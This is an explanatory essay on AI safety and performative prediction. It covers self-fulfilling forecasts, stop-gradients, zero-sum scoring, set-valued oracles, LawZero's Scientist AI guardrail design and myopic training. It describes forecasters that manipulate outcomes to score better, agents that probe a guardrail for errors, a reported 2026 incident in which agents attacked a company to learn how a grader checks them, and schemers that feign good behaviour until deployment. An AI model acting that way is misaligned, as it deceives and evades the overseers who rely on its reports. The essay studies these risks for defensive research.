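Ordinary supervised training stops this gradient by default, because the software receives each outcome $Y$ as a 1 or a 0, with no formula for how the forecast affected it. The update is proportional to $2(Y-p)$, which averages $2(f(p)-p)$, the first part of the slope. An engineer has to add an explicit stop-gradient only when the training program contains a differentiable model of how people react to the forecast.

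### How dishonest the best-scoring forecast can be

Oesterheld and colleagues found that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem for every response curve. For each rule, there is a curve with only one fixed point where some inaccurate forecast scores higher than the fixed point does. Under fairly mild assumptions about the curve, a best-scoring forecast strictly between the extremes is almost never a fixed point.

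They also proved limits on the dishonesty. For squared error and a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring forecast satisfies

$$|p - f(p)| \;\le\; L\,\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope of $f$. If $L$ is below 1, the forecast is also within $\frac{L}{1-L}\left|p-\frac{1}{2}\right|$ of the fixed point. Suppose the slope is 0.4 and the fixed point is 60%. The best-scoring forecast is then 80%, and the true probability is 68%. Both limits hold exactly in this case, so moderate influence is enough to make a forecast wrong by 12 percentage points.

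For yes-or-no events, a designer can craft a rule that makes the error as small as they like, but the stakes then vary enormously from one probability to another. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. They proved that any rule that limits the error tightly enough has this defect, and that no rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

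In simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated linear responses, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 from the true distribution and 0.15 from the fixed point, in straight-line distance. Because the responses were arbitrary, the figures can't be used to predict the size of the error in a real market, but they suggest that the dishonesty isn't confined to contrived cases.

### Where repeated updating leads

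Suppose the startup's forecaster starts with a forecast of 0 and then, in each round, announces the probability that its previous forecast produced. Its forecasts are 0, 0.3, 0.48, 0.588, 0.653 and so on, approaching 0.75. Each round closes 40% of the remaining gap to 0.75.

This kind of complete refitting converges to a fixed point from nearby starting points if the slope of $f$ there is between −1 and 1. Treutlein and Hudson proved that small gradient steps need only a slope below 1, provided the forecaster starts close enough and the functions are smooth. The difference matters for self-defeating forecasts. If drivers avoid a road when an app predicts a jam, the chance of a jam might be $f(p) = 1.25 - 1.5p$ for forecasts near the middle of the range, which gives a fixed point of 0.5. A forecaster that starts at 0.6 and refits completely announces 0.35, then 0.725, then 0.1625, moving further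 away each time. With gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the forecasts average 0.55, then 0.525, and the average approaches 0.5.

Some response curves have no fixed point. Suppose a driver brakes only if the announced risk of a crash is above 60%, and braking cuts the risk from 80% to 5%. Completely refitting the forecast after each outcome would make it alternate between 80% and 5%, and it would be wrong by 75 points every time. Adjusting it in small steps would keep it around 60%, so the driver would brake only some of the time. Learning from public outcomes therefore works poorly when people want warnings, because each successful warning counts as a mistake.

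Armstrong's backwards-facing oracle is a variant that fits its forecast to all past outcomes instead of only the latest ones. Treutlein and Hudson showed that if a version trained by gradient descent settles on a forecast strictly between 0 and 1, that forecast must be a fixed point. Convergence can be slow. If the startup's forecaster announced the average of all past outcomes, it would still forecast about 0.72 after 1,000 rounds, because the results of its early forecasts would remain in the average.

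Such an oracle can also confirm a false pattern. Suppose a newspaper uses an AI to forecast runs on many similar banks, and in the first few months the banks with blue logos happen to fail more often. The AI forecasts a 90% risk for those banks and 10% for the rest. Both figures are fixed points of the bank-run curve, so runs occur at about the forecast rates, and the data now support a connection between logos and insolvency. Armstrong raised this problem with a similar example and attributed it to fitting a function that leaves out the oracle's own past forecasts.

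All these calculations assume that the forecaster learns from the same public that will react to it. A company is more likely to test a forecaster on some of its users and then release it to everyone. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse this situation in *Performative Learning Theory*, using the example of a routing app tested in San Francisco before its release across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test users make the forecasts come true and the wider public makes them fail. The paper proves limits on the resulting error that depend on the number of test users and on how many of them changed their behaviour.

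Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the result with German employment records, in a setting where people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment are more likely to get job training. The more people get training because of the predictions, the weaker the guarantee on the model's performance across the whole population. A stop-gradient doesn't help, because the predictions' influence weakens the guarantee even if the forecaster has no incentive to use that influence.

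### How credit for influence returns

Whether the gradient through a forecast's effect on the world is actually stopped depends on how the algorithm computes its update. Treutlein and Hudson point out that some standard methods put that part of the gradient back.

When policy-gradient training, such as REINFORCE, is applied to public forecasts, their scores include the benefit of having influenced the event, so the startup's forecaster moves towards a forecast of 1. Q-learning has the same result because a forecast of 1 has the highest score in the table, −0.10.

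This matters for language models because developers often use policy gradients to train models that write their answers as text. The method is harmless for questions about the past, whose outcomes a new forecast can't change. It becomes a problem if developers also train on the outcomes of forecasts the model has already made in public.

One possible remedy is based on decoupled approval. The model draws two forecasts independently, and the developers publish one and score the other against what happens. The scored forecast doesn't influence the outcome, so the policy gradient no longer includes credit for influence. Treutlein and Hudson mention this option for scores that can't be differentiated.

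An outer loop can undo the effect of stopping the gradient without changing the update. Suppose engineers search for the best training settings by comparing the loss accumulated over a long run. The expected loss per forecast is 0.1875 for a forecaster that settles at 0.75, but only 0.10 for a faulty one that rounds every forecast up to 1. The search therefore keeps the faulty one, much as population-based training favoured learners that had changed their own inputs. The engineers could avoid this by comparing forecasters only on events that the forecasts can't influence.

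Researchers who study performative prediction often deliberately optimise through a prediction's effect on the data, which a stop-gradient prevents. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the performative optimum typically more desirable than a stable point because it has the lowest possible loss. Their survey covers methods that model how the data respond to a prediction and account for that response when optimising. This is reasonable when the loss measures what the designers care about, but a forecaster's loss can also fall because the event has become easier to predict. An engineer who uses one of these methods to reduce a forecaster's error could therefore restore the incentive that a stop-gradient removes.

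Stable models have the practical advantage of being easier to verify than optimal ones. An engineer can check that a model is stable by confirming that it is the best fit to the data it produces, while checking that it is optimal requires comparing it with every alternative, each judged on the data that alternative would produce. Kehrenberg and colleagues also note that repeated retraining can usually find a stable point quickly if the data respond smoothly, whereas iterative methods are guaranteed to find the optimum only under much stronger assumptions.

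### Settling on a bad forecast

A stop-gradient forecaster has no incentive to choose one fixed point over another, but training still leads it to one. The bank-run curve has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Its slope at 60% is about 1.2, so small errors there grow. A forecaster that starts a little below 60% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts a little above drifts up to 90%. Whether the bank survives may depend on the network's initial settings or on a few early outcomes.

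Chance also weakly favours predictable events. Each update uses a single outcome, so the forecast fluctuates more when an event is uncertain than when it is nearly certain. Other things being equal, these fluctuations are more likely to move the forecaster away from a fixed point where the event is uncertain. This effect is much weaker than that of deliberately optimising the score, as Armstrong noted of the backwards-facing oracle, but both favour predictable events.

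A forecaster cannot choose between fixed points if there is only one, and a slope that stays between −1 and 1 guarantees this. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such forecasters only where a unique and desirable fixed point exists. To establish that, a designer would need to know a good deal about how the public reacts to forecasts. A unique fixed point could still be a bad outcome. If the startup's response curve described a bank run instead, a forecast of 0 would leave a 30% risk, and repeatedly correcting the forecast to match the resulting risk would raise that risk to 75%.

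Armstrong has argued that self-confirming forecasts can be far worse than this when the answer is a long text instead of a number. The text could predict an event and also persuade its readers to bring it about. Armstrong at first thought that a backwards-facing oracle was very unlikely to find such a text, because slightly different texts wouldn't work and so nothing would lead the oracle to it gradually. Armstrong later withdrew this argument after coming to believe that there are smoother routes to manipulation. A commenter had also objected that a more capable system might infer that such a text exists without first finding anything close to it.

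### Scoring forecasters against each other

An alternative to a stop-gradient is to divide influence among many forecasters. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a simple prediction market in which the public hears a weighted average of the traders' forecasts. With squared error and the startup's response curve, a trader who supplies 1% of the weight has an incentive to misreport by at most 0.3 percentage points. If every trader has a small weight, the market's forecast is close to a fixed point. A single trader with a large weight can still make the average inaccurate, even when the small traders forecast the outcome almost perfectly.

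*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes a stronger remedy, in which each forecaster's payoff is its own score minus the average score of its rivals, so the payoffs always add up to zero. If an event becomes easier to predict, every forecaster's score rises equally, and the subtraction cancels the benefit.

In the startup example, suppose two forecasters compete, the public hears the average of their forecasts, and one of them announces 0.75. If the other announces $x$, its expected payoff is $-0.4(x-0.75)^2$, which is highest at $x = 0.75$. Announcing 1 no longer maximizes its payoff, although it would still make the event more certain.

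In Hudson's own setting, a decision maker asks what would happen after each possible action and then chooses one. If the forecast can affect the outcome only through this decision, it has no effect once the action is fixed, but the forecaster can still influence which action is chosen. In an example that Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, the first action has a 50% chance of success and the second has 25%. Suppose the forecaster is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it is honest, the decision maker takes the first action and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it falsely gives the first action a 20% chance, the decision maker takes the second, which halves the chance of success but raises the forecaster's expected score to −0.56.

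With two forecasters, the decision maker can use the more favourable forecast for each action and take the action that looks best. If one forecaster gives too low a forecast for the first action and the other is honest, the decision maker relies on the honest forecast of 50%, and the dishonest forecaster loses by 0.22 on average. If one gives too high a forecast for the second action, the decision maker takes that action, and the forecaster loses because its forecast is less accurate. If both told the same lie, each would score zero, but either could score higher by telling the truth.

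Hudson proved that, in every equilibrium of this scheme, the decision maker takes the action it would most prefer if it knew the truth, and the forecasts for that action are accurate. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so designers can't expect the incentive for honesty to arise by accident. Forecasts for the other actions may be inaccurate. The decision maker can improve them by sometimes choosing at random among acceptable actions, without risking a terrible one.

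The actions also have to be specific enough. If a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecast can still influence what the professor orders there. Hudson shows that a decision maker can search a very long list of detailed actions efficiently by repeatedly dividing it in half.

Hudson tested the scheme in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let the training signal pass through the decision maker's choice. Without any safeguard, the model learned to steer the decision maker towards predictable actions. It became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision maker's benefit levelled off early. Models trained on zero-sum scores kept improving on both measures.

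In another experiment, Hudson compared ways of retraining a model that had already learned to manipulate. Stopping the gradient through the decision maker's choice and training against an identical copy gave almost the same result, since their updates are nearly identical. A third method removed the manipulation faster and more thoroughly. The model made two different forecasts, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and Hudson scored each against the other. He suspects that the disagreement between forecasts led the decision maker to try more actions, which gave the model more to learn from. The results are promising, but they come from a toy environment with known probabilities.

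These experiments are relevant to a weakness of stop-gradients. In a comment on *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson doubts that training a forecaster only on events it can't affect will give it the right incentives for events it can affect. Zero-sum training can include events the forecaster can affect.

The main theorems assume that all the forecasters have the same information. Otherwise, a forecaster with more information than its rival about one action would expect to win if the decision maker took that action, so it would have a reason to promote it. Hudson considers this less worrying when both forecasts come from one model, and leaves the general case open. An outer loop of selection could also undo the scheme. An engineer who compared pairs of forecasters by their ordinary accuracy would favour pairs that made events more predictable, because subtracting one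 score from the other cancels the benefit of predictability only within each pair.

### Reporting every consistent answer

Zero-sum scoring removes the reward for influence but doesn't determine which of several fixed points the forecasters will announce. If two newspapers' AIs both forecast a 90% chance of a bank run, they would tie, and they would also tie if both forecast 10%. Heitzig's set-valued oracle removes the choice between fixed points by following a rule that designers set in advance.

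Let $f(C)$ be the probability of the event once people have heard the reported set $C$. The reactions to all the parts of $C$ form the set

$$F(C) = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}.$$

The oracle reports the smallest set for which $F(C) = C$. Such a set always exists, because a larger report has more parts and so $F(C)$ can only grow as $C$ grows. To find it, the oracle starts with the value that would occur if it reported nothing. It then adds the values that reactions to this one would produce, and continues until no new values appear, adding any limit the values approach.

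Heitzig describes a startup for which forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would all prove accurate if announced. With no forecast, its chance of success is 40%. A founder who kept asking an ordinary oracle for updates would end up at 10%, because the forecasts would rise to 90% only if they started above 80%. An oracle that may report only a continuous range would answer 10% to 40%, assuming that readers' reaction to a range always lies among their reactions to the values in it.

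That condition can fail. In Heitzig's calculation, uncertainty unsettled the founder and pulled the outcome back towards 40%. When the forecast didn't have to be a continuous range, the smallest set ran from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. Heitzig also describes a more even-handed version that must include every single-number forecast that would come true. This version produces a forecast of 10% to 90%, which treats the possible futures alike but gives the founder very little information.

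The smaller range still depends on a starting point, but that point is now a fact about the public rather than an accident of training. On the bank-run curve, under the same condition, the range would be 10% to 20% if the risk without a forecast were 20%, and 70% to 90% if the public were already nervous and that risk were 70%. The oracle would have no discretion in either case, but its report could still make a panic worse.

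This design also needs a stop-gradient. One network predicts how people would react to each possible report, and a separate search uses those predictions to choose the report. Heitzig notes that the network is trained only for accuracy as long as no gradient runs back through the choice of report. If engineers compared complete systems by their accuracy in use, they could still favour a network whose mistakes led to reports that made events more certain. Such mistakes would be hard to detect, because engineers can observe only how people reacted to the report they received, not how they would have reacted to others. Heitzig leaves open how the network should learn to predict those other reactions.

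## Training a predictor whose deployment never feeds back

Stop-gradient forecasters and counterfactual oracles keep learning while people use them, so they need a way to separate a forecast's accuracy from its influence. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this problem by finishing each round of training on a fixed dataset before anyone acts on its answers. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing it. Bengio and fifteen colleagues, including Michael Cohen, one of BoMAI's designers, argue for its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published in June 2026 and revised in July.

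The central component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Unlike BoMAI, which is designed to maximize reward but has nothing to gain outside its room, the Predictor is supposed to have no preferences about the world at all.

### Separating facts from what people said

Severing the Predictor from the consequences of its answers wouldn't help if it picked up goals some other way. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, often to persuade or please, and LawZero worries that the models absorb those aims along with the facts.

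LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a first step, contextualisation, that sorts the training data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven mathematical results count as facts. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of the claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth, which is false even though it is true that Ptolemy wrote it.

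The Predictor still has to judge whether such claims are true. When a record says that somebody made a claim, a second network, the Explainer, must include "the claim is true" among the possible explanations, and the Predictor assigns that explanation a probability. Suppose 70% of a certain kind of product are safe, and companies describe 99% of the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones as safe. A company's statement that its product is safe then raises the probability of safety only from 70% to 72%.

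Training aims at the Bayesian posterior, which is what a prior $P_0$ becomes after taking account of the $n$ records in the dataset $D_n$:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

Here $y$ is the statement in question and $x$ is its context. The training loss is zero only when all the Predictor's answers equal this posterior. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so the Predictor approximates it.

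A separate program, the scaffold, decides which answers to release. It uses the Predictor as a guardrail. For a harm the designers chose in advance, the Predictor estimates the probability if the scaffold releases the answer and the probability if it doesn't. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of the harm by at least a set amount.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns no prediction. If the risk of harm without an answer were 10%, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds of harm by about 1.35.

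### What training may not use

In consequence-invariant training, no training signal depends on what happens after a model's outputs reach the world. Bengio and colleagues apply this requirement to the training objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing between saved versions of the network. None of these may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the real, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers.

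| Practice | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on what happened after people read an answer | No |
| Updating the Predictor on the results of its own public answers during the same run | No |
| Choosing between saved versions by their error after deployment | No |
| Rewarding answers for an expected reduction in later errors | No |
| Choosing between saved versions by their error on the fixed dataset | Yes |
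| Training the Predictor to say what would follow from a given answer | Yes |
| Recording the effects of old answers in the dataset for a later run | Yes |

The fourth row is there because a learner might not need real feedback to discover that influencing the world can reduce its errors. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) explains that a system with a good model of the world could work out how biased predictions would lower its future errors, for instance by influencing engineers to give it more computing power.

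One way to meet the requirement is to divide the objective in two:

$$J(Q) = J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}};\, D_n) + J_{\text{future}}(Q_{\text{future}};\, \text{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})).$$

The first term fits the Predictor's explanations to the data. The second makes its forecasts follow from those explanations, and the stop-gradient, $\text{sg}$, prevents the forecasts from changing the explanations. Without the stop-gradient, training could lower the loss by favoring false explanations of the past that make the future easier to forecast.

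The paper also gives a formal version of the requirement, based on symmetry. Imagine relabelling the possible futures without changing the past or any prior probability, like swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Write $\sigma Q$ for the twin that the relabelling $\sigma$ makes of a Predictor $Q$, and $T(Q \to Q')$ for the probability that one training update turns $Q$ into $Q'$. Training is then consequence-invariant when

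$$T(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q') = T(Q \to Q').$$

In other words, training may not treat a Predictor differently from its relabelled twin.

An example from the paper shows what this kind of symmetry rules out. A counter starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right is whatever the Predictor announces, between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is correct. A Predictor could steer the counter towards +5 by announcing 75% whenever it was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above. But a Predictor that treats left and right alike must announce 50% at zero, and must give a step right from any position the same chance as a step left from the opposite position, so it can't favour +5 over −5.

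The predictor could still hold the counter near zero by announcing 75% when the counter is to the left of zero and 25% when it is to the right, because that rule is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and say they haven't analysed how many useful symmetries exist in the real world. For example, a bank's survival and its collapse aren't mirror images of each other, so the formal condition may not constrain a forecast about them. In such cases the safety argument has to rely on the plain rule about training signals, and the exact relationship between that rule and the formal condition is unsettled.

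### Forecasting the effects of its own answers

A good forecaster of bank runs has to know that a forecast can start one. The scaffold can therefore ask the Predictor how likely a run would be if the newspaper announced 10%, or 60%, or any other figure $q$. In the paper's notation this is

$$Q\big(y \mid x,\, do(\tilde{Q} = q)\big),$$

where $\tilde{Q}$ is the published answer and $do$ marks it as something imposed from outside. If a reader merely came across a forecast of 90%, that would be evidence that the bank was already in trouble, since the forecaster presumably had reasons. If the scaffold imposes the figure, it reveals nothing about the bank's past and only changes what depositors do next.

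The Predictor trains on questions about the effects of announcing a forecast, but no gradient runs back from the predicted effects into its choice of answer. Fornasiere and colleagues call answering such questions accurately an open problem. The dataset can't contain reactions to announcements nobody has made, so the Predictor has to generalise from how people reacted to other forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding results from small staged situations in which a forecast influences the outcome to the dataset.

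An answer is consistent if the Predictor forecasts that it will be a fixed point, as 10%, 60% and 90% are on the bank-run curve. The scaffold then chooses among the consistent answers using criteria that its designers must state openly and audit. The 2026 paper allows it to choose the answer with the lowest predicted harm, which here is 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues instead suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the answer that implies the least certainty about the future, which would presumably be 60%.

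What happens to the bank may depend on which rule the designers pick. Scientist AI still requires this decision, but moves it from the network's weights to a line of code that people can read and argue about.

If no consistent answer exists, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. This works badly for the driver who brakes only when the announced risk of a crash is above 60%. If the scaffold announces 60%, the true risk is 80%, a gap of 20 points between the two. Any higher figure makes the driver brake and leaves a gap of at least 55 points. The scaffold would therefore announce 60%, and the driver wouldn't brake. The guardrail wouldn't block this answer, because the driver is no more likely to crash after hearing 60% than after hearing nothing. To get a useful warning, the designers would need a criterion that favours the safer outcome over the more consistent answer.

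### Why a dangerous Predictor should be rare

Even if training never rewards harmful influence, it might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability of this. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the chosen harm by more than a set threshold, compared with never answering.

The argument groups Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are still random, and let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

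$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The proof takes a few lines, because the inequality follows almost directly from the definitions. What matters is whether the two numbers are small.

The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. The paper gives the example of a Predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually make its users ill. To let this happen to 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be $10^{-20000}$.

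However, errors in a neural network aren't independent, and according to the paper, its theorem doesn't assume they are. A single bad habit, such as judging each message without regard to the conversation so far, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If one in 1,000 equally accurate Predictors had a habit sufficient to cause the harm, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least $10^{-3}$. A related caveat in the appendix is that the rarity can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions to which the loss is insensitive.

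Rarity alone also does little to prevent training from producing a dangerous Predictor. In the 2025 talk, Bengio compared such a Predictor to a winning strategy in Go. If one move in 100 is good and a game takes about 100 moves, random play has a $10^{-200}$ chance of choosing a good move every time. Engineers still routinely train programs that win, because the training signal rewards winning. The argument therefore depends heavily on $C_{\text{bad}}$. Severing matters here because training that does not reward consequences does not directly favor Predictors that cause the harm.

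Training could still favour dangerous Predictors for a reason unrelated to the harm they cause. Networks often learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and judging messages one at a time is simpler than tracking a long conversation. Training might pass through a stage when many Predictors judge messages this way, even though nobody rewarded the resulting harm. Bengio and colleagues expect such accidental correlations to be weak, but they haven't measured either number. Researchers could refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm it.

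Readers who reject this part of the argument can use a simpler one that doesn't need $C_{\text{bad}}$. If the Predictor gets close enough to the posterior, it inherits whatever safety the posterior has. However, this gives no assurance about a Predictor whose training stopped early.

Both arguments assume that the posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the effects added up, a risk of one in a million would become about 2%, even though every answer might have passed the check. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so if the dataset contains too little evidence of some hazard, the Predictor can overlook it and still not count as dangerous.

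The paper also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, rigged data or groups of interacting Predictors, among other things. It specifies what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. When an audience member asked in 2025 which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio pointed to the unobserved statements, whose meaning could drift during training. For example, "This action is safe" might come to mean "people would call this action safe", and the guardrail would then predict opinions about harm. Bengio had arguments against such drift but couldn't rule it out, and proposed tests to detect it.

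### Retraining, selection and agents

The requirement applies to each training run separately, so the effects of earlier answers may enter the dataset for the next run, just as hospital records may include deaths that an earlier prediction helped to cause. The next Predictor is better able to account for these effects than Armstrong's backwards-facing oracle, which left out its own past forecasts. If the new dataset records that a newspaper announced a 90% risk for banks with blue logos, the Predictor can attribute the bank runs that followed to the announcement instead of the logos. That becomes harder once other people have repeated the forecast, because much of its influence then looks like ordinary opinion.

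The earlier Predictor gets no credit for those effects as long as each run starts from a new, randomly initialized network, but developers might prefer to save money by continuing to train the old one. The requirement sets no minimum interval between runs, and retraining the old network every day on the results of the previous day's answers would be very close to the on-policy loop that the requirement forbids.

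Selection by developers is harder to prevent. The paper rules out letting deployment results shape the choice of later Predictors, but people normally use such results to manage a product. If a guardrail lets an attack through, its owners will want to replace it, and customers will leave a forecaster that is often wrong. Over several generations this would favour Predictors whose answers make events easier to predict, for the same reason that a search for the lowest loss kept the startup forecaster that rounded everything up to 1. Developers could instead add each failure to the next dataset as evidence and compare candidates only on fixed data. They would then have to ignore that one version had done better in use, and they couldn't stop customers from choosing on that basis.

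The most demanding test is to put the Predictor inside an agent. LawZero first intends to use the Predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents, where it would block actions that are too likely to cause harm. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, to interrupt an essential service, and to open a new weakness.

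The agent in this arrangement may have been trained on outcomes, and it may look for actions that the Predictor misjudges. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000. An agent that tries 10,000 independent plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The paper's accuracy results don't rule this out. They imply that confident errors become rare among the questions people typically ask, but an agent searching for errors doesn't ask typical questions. Bengio acknowledged in 2025 that designers would have to prevent agents from exploiting the guardrail in this way.

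Agents have already tried to learn how their overseers work. *AI Safety* recounts a 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how an automated grader would check their work, so that they could evade a check that didn't in fact exist. The article also recommends surrounding the Predictor with restricted permissions, independent verification and human approval, which is sensible whether or not one accepts the theorem.

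LawZero also wants to turn the Predictor into an agent. Bengio told Wiblin in April 2026 that one could ask it how likely each action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and choose actions accordingly. Bengio believes a modified form of training can give such an agent the same kind of guarantee, but the published theorem doesn't cover it. A program that always takes the action with the best forecast pursues a goal even if the forecaster doesn't, and any error that makes a bad action look good affects what the program does. Under the paper's rules, the scaffold may use tools such as databases and simulations to improve an answer, but training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would break the requirement.

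### What the Predictor gives up

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The paper supports only the narrower claim that the same training objective penalises both inaccuracy and coordinated deception. It doesn't compare Scientist AI with systems that learn from outcomes.

The Predictor can still learn which programs worked and which proofs succeeded, because executed code and proven theorems count as facts. Bengio and colleagues also argue that contextualised data keep everything a language model needs to predict the next word, although they haven't tested whether a Predictor would match a language model in practice. But the Predictor can't try something in the world, see what happens and improve directly from the result. It can learn from new results only through a later dataset, and it gets no reward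 for finding a plan that works for reasons nobody had recorded.

For a pure forecaster, the lack of feedback from deployment may be a minor drawback. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, it can be trained without hiding any of its answers. The drawback is greater for long tasks such as running a company or a research project, where success depends on adjusting to events. An agent built on the Predictor would have to compensate by reasoning from its model of the world, and nobody has shown how well that works.

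*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique of the earlier proposal, argues that the loss is fatal. Doing science well means seeking out information, and observation alone often can't distinguish a cause from a correlation, so a system that never acts would fall behind systems that do. The critique is right about correlations, but the Predictor can learn from experiments it doesn't run. Its data can include the results of other people's randomised trials, and under the 2026 paper's proposal, the scaffold or human researchers could gather new information.

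The objection is stronger where nobody has run the experiment that would distinguish between competing theories. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit all the past data equally well, the system averages over them and has no drive to find out which is true. Someone else therefore has to decide to test them.

According to the same critique, a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building a dangerous agent to do it. LawZero would address such risks with the guardrail, which would withhold the recommendation if it predicted the harm. The guardrail can be no more reliable than the Predictor's forecast of what people would do with the advice, and the theorem doesn't cover people who misuse an honest answer.

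Wiblin objected that leading companies would already be investing in the approach if it really made models more capable. Bengio replied that the companies didn't yet understand the idea, since the mathematics was still unpublished, and that competition kept them focused on small changes to their existing methods. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence that Scientist AI would perform as well.

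Such evidence will have to come from experiments, and the 2026 paper reports none. LawZero says it is testing the components separately at increasing scale, and it announced in July that the chip-maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for this work (LawZero, 2026). According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Wiblin's summary of the interview put LawZero's philanthropic funding at about $35 million and the cost of a full-scale model in the billions.

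A cheaper prototype could start from an existing language model and retrain it on contextualised data. Bengio and colleagues think this could provide evidence of the method's advantages in safety and reasoning. But their design starts from a randomly initialised network, and a language model has already learned to imitate people. A prototype could therefore show that the new objective improves honesty without testing the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare at the start of training.

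## Whether a trained model keeps the limits of its training

Severing determines what training rewards, but not what the trained model aims for. A clerk paid by the day may work well because they want the wages, or because they hope to run the firm in ten years. Daily pay doesn't reward that ambition, but it doesn't discourage it either, as long as the ambition leads to good work each day.

*Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) distinguishes myopic training, a property of the learning process, from myopic cognition, a property of how the trained model makes choices. It calls what the training environment gives out "reward" and what the model tries to maximise "utility". A severing method restricts reward, but this does not guarantee that utility will be restricted in the same way. The MONA paper includes this caveat about its own method.

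Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes three families of motivation that would fit training equally well. A fitness-seeker aims to be deployed, or aims at something that closely leads to deployment, such as reward. A schemer aims at something it could achieve once deployed. A kludge is a mix of other motivations that together happen to produce high-scoring behaviour. Under MONA, a schemer could earn full approval by taking the steps its overseer considers useful while it waits to be deployed.

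### Approval that requires foresight

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training makes learning much harder without any clear gain in safety. An overseer who gives only immediate approval has to judge an email before anyone answers it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning can wait for the answer and reward the email based on it. If the approval reflects an action's long-term value, the learner does best by estimating that value itself, which may require planning far ahead.

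Ngo supported this with an equivalence. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval for action $a$ in state $s$, and let $s'$ be the next state. An ordinary learner with discount factor $\gamma$ has the same best actions as the myopic one if its reward is

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

Suppose an editor's approval is always 5 for a sober article and 4 for an inflammatory one, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The equivalent rewards are $5 - 0.9 \times 5 = 0.5$ and $4 - 0.9 \times 5 = -0.5$. A learner that always picks the sober article receives 0.5 at every step. After discounting, these rewards add up to 5, the same as the editor's approval.

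Ngo acknowledged that the equivalence fails if the learner can tamper with its training, because a myopic learner has much less reason to look for chances to tamper. Ngo answered that changing the training code would be too hard to do by accident, so a model that managed it must already have had that goal. This argument was more convincing in 2020 than it is today, when coding agents often work alongside the programs that grade them.

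In Ngo's example of manipulation, which is harder to dismiss, a model writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the finished book would contain propaganda in favour of AI. The overseer has to predict the rest of the book to judge the first paragraph, and the predicted propaganda may influence the overseer. A vaguer prediction would avoid this, but Ngo doubts it would be good enough for demanding work. For example, someone overseeing the construction of a rocket might have to foresee which nuts and bolts it will need months later.

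Rohin Shah agreed that myopic training needn't produce myopic thinking, but defended it because small mistakes in approval, unlike those in a reward function, probably can't encourage catastrophic behaviour. For example, a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles to collect points, which a person judging each move wouldn't have approved of. Ngo replied that people judge actions by predicting their outcomes, so approval would have the same flaws as reward. Alex Turner thought that many nearly independent judgements would have to go wrong together to produce a dangerous policy. Ngo answered that the judgements aren't independent, because the overseer applies the same standard to all of them.

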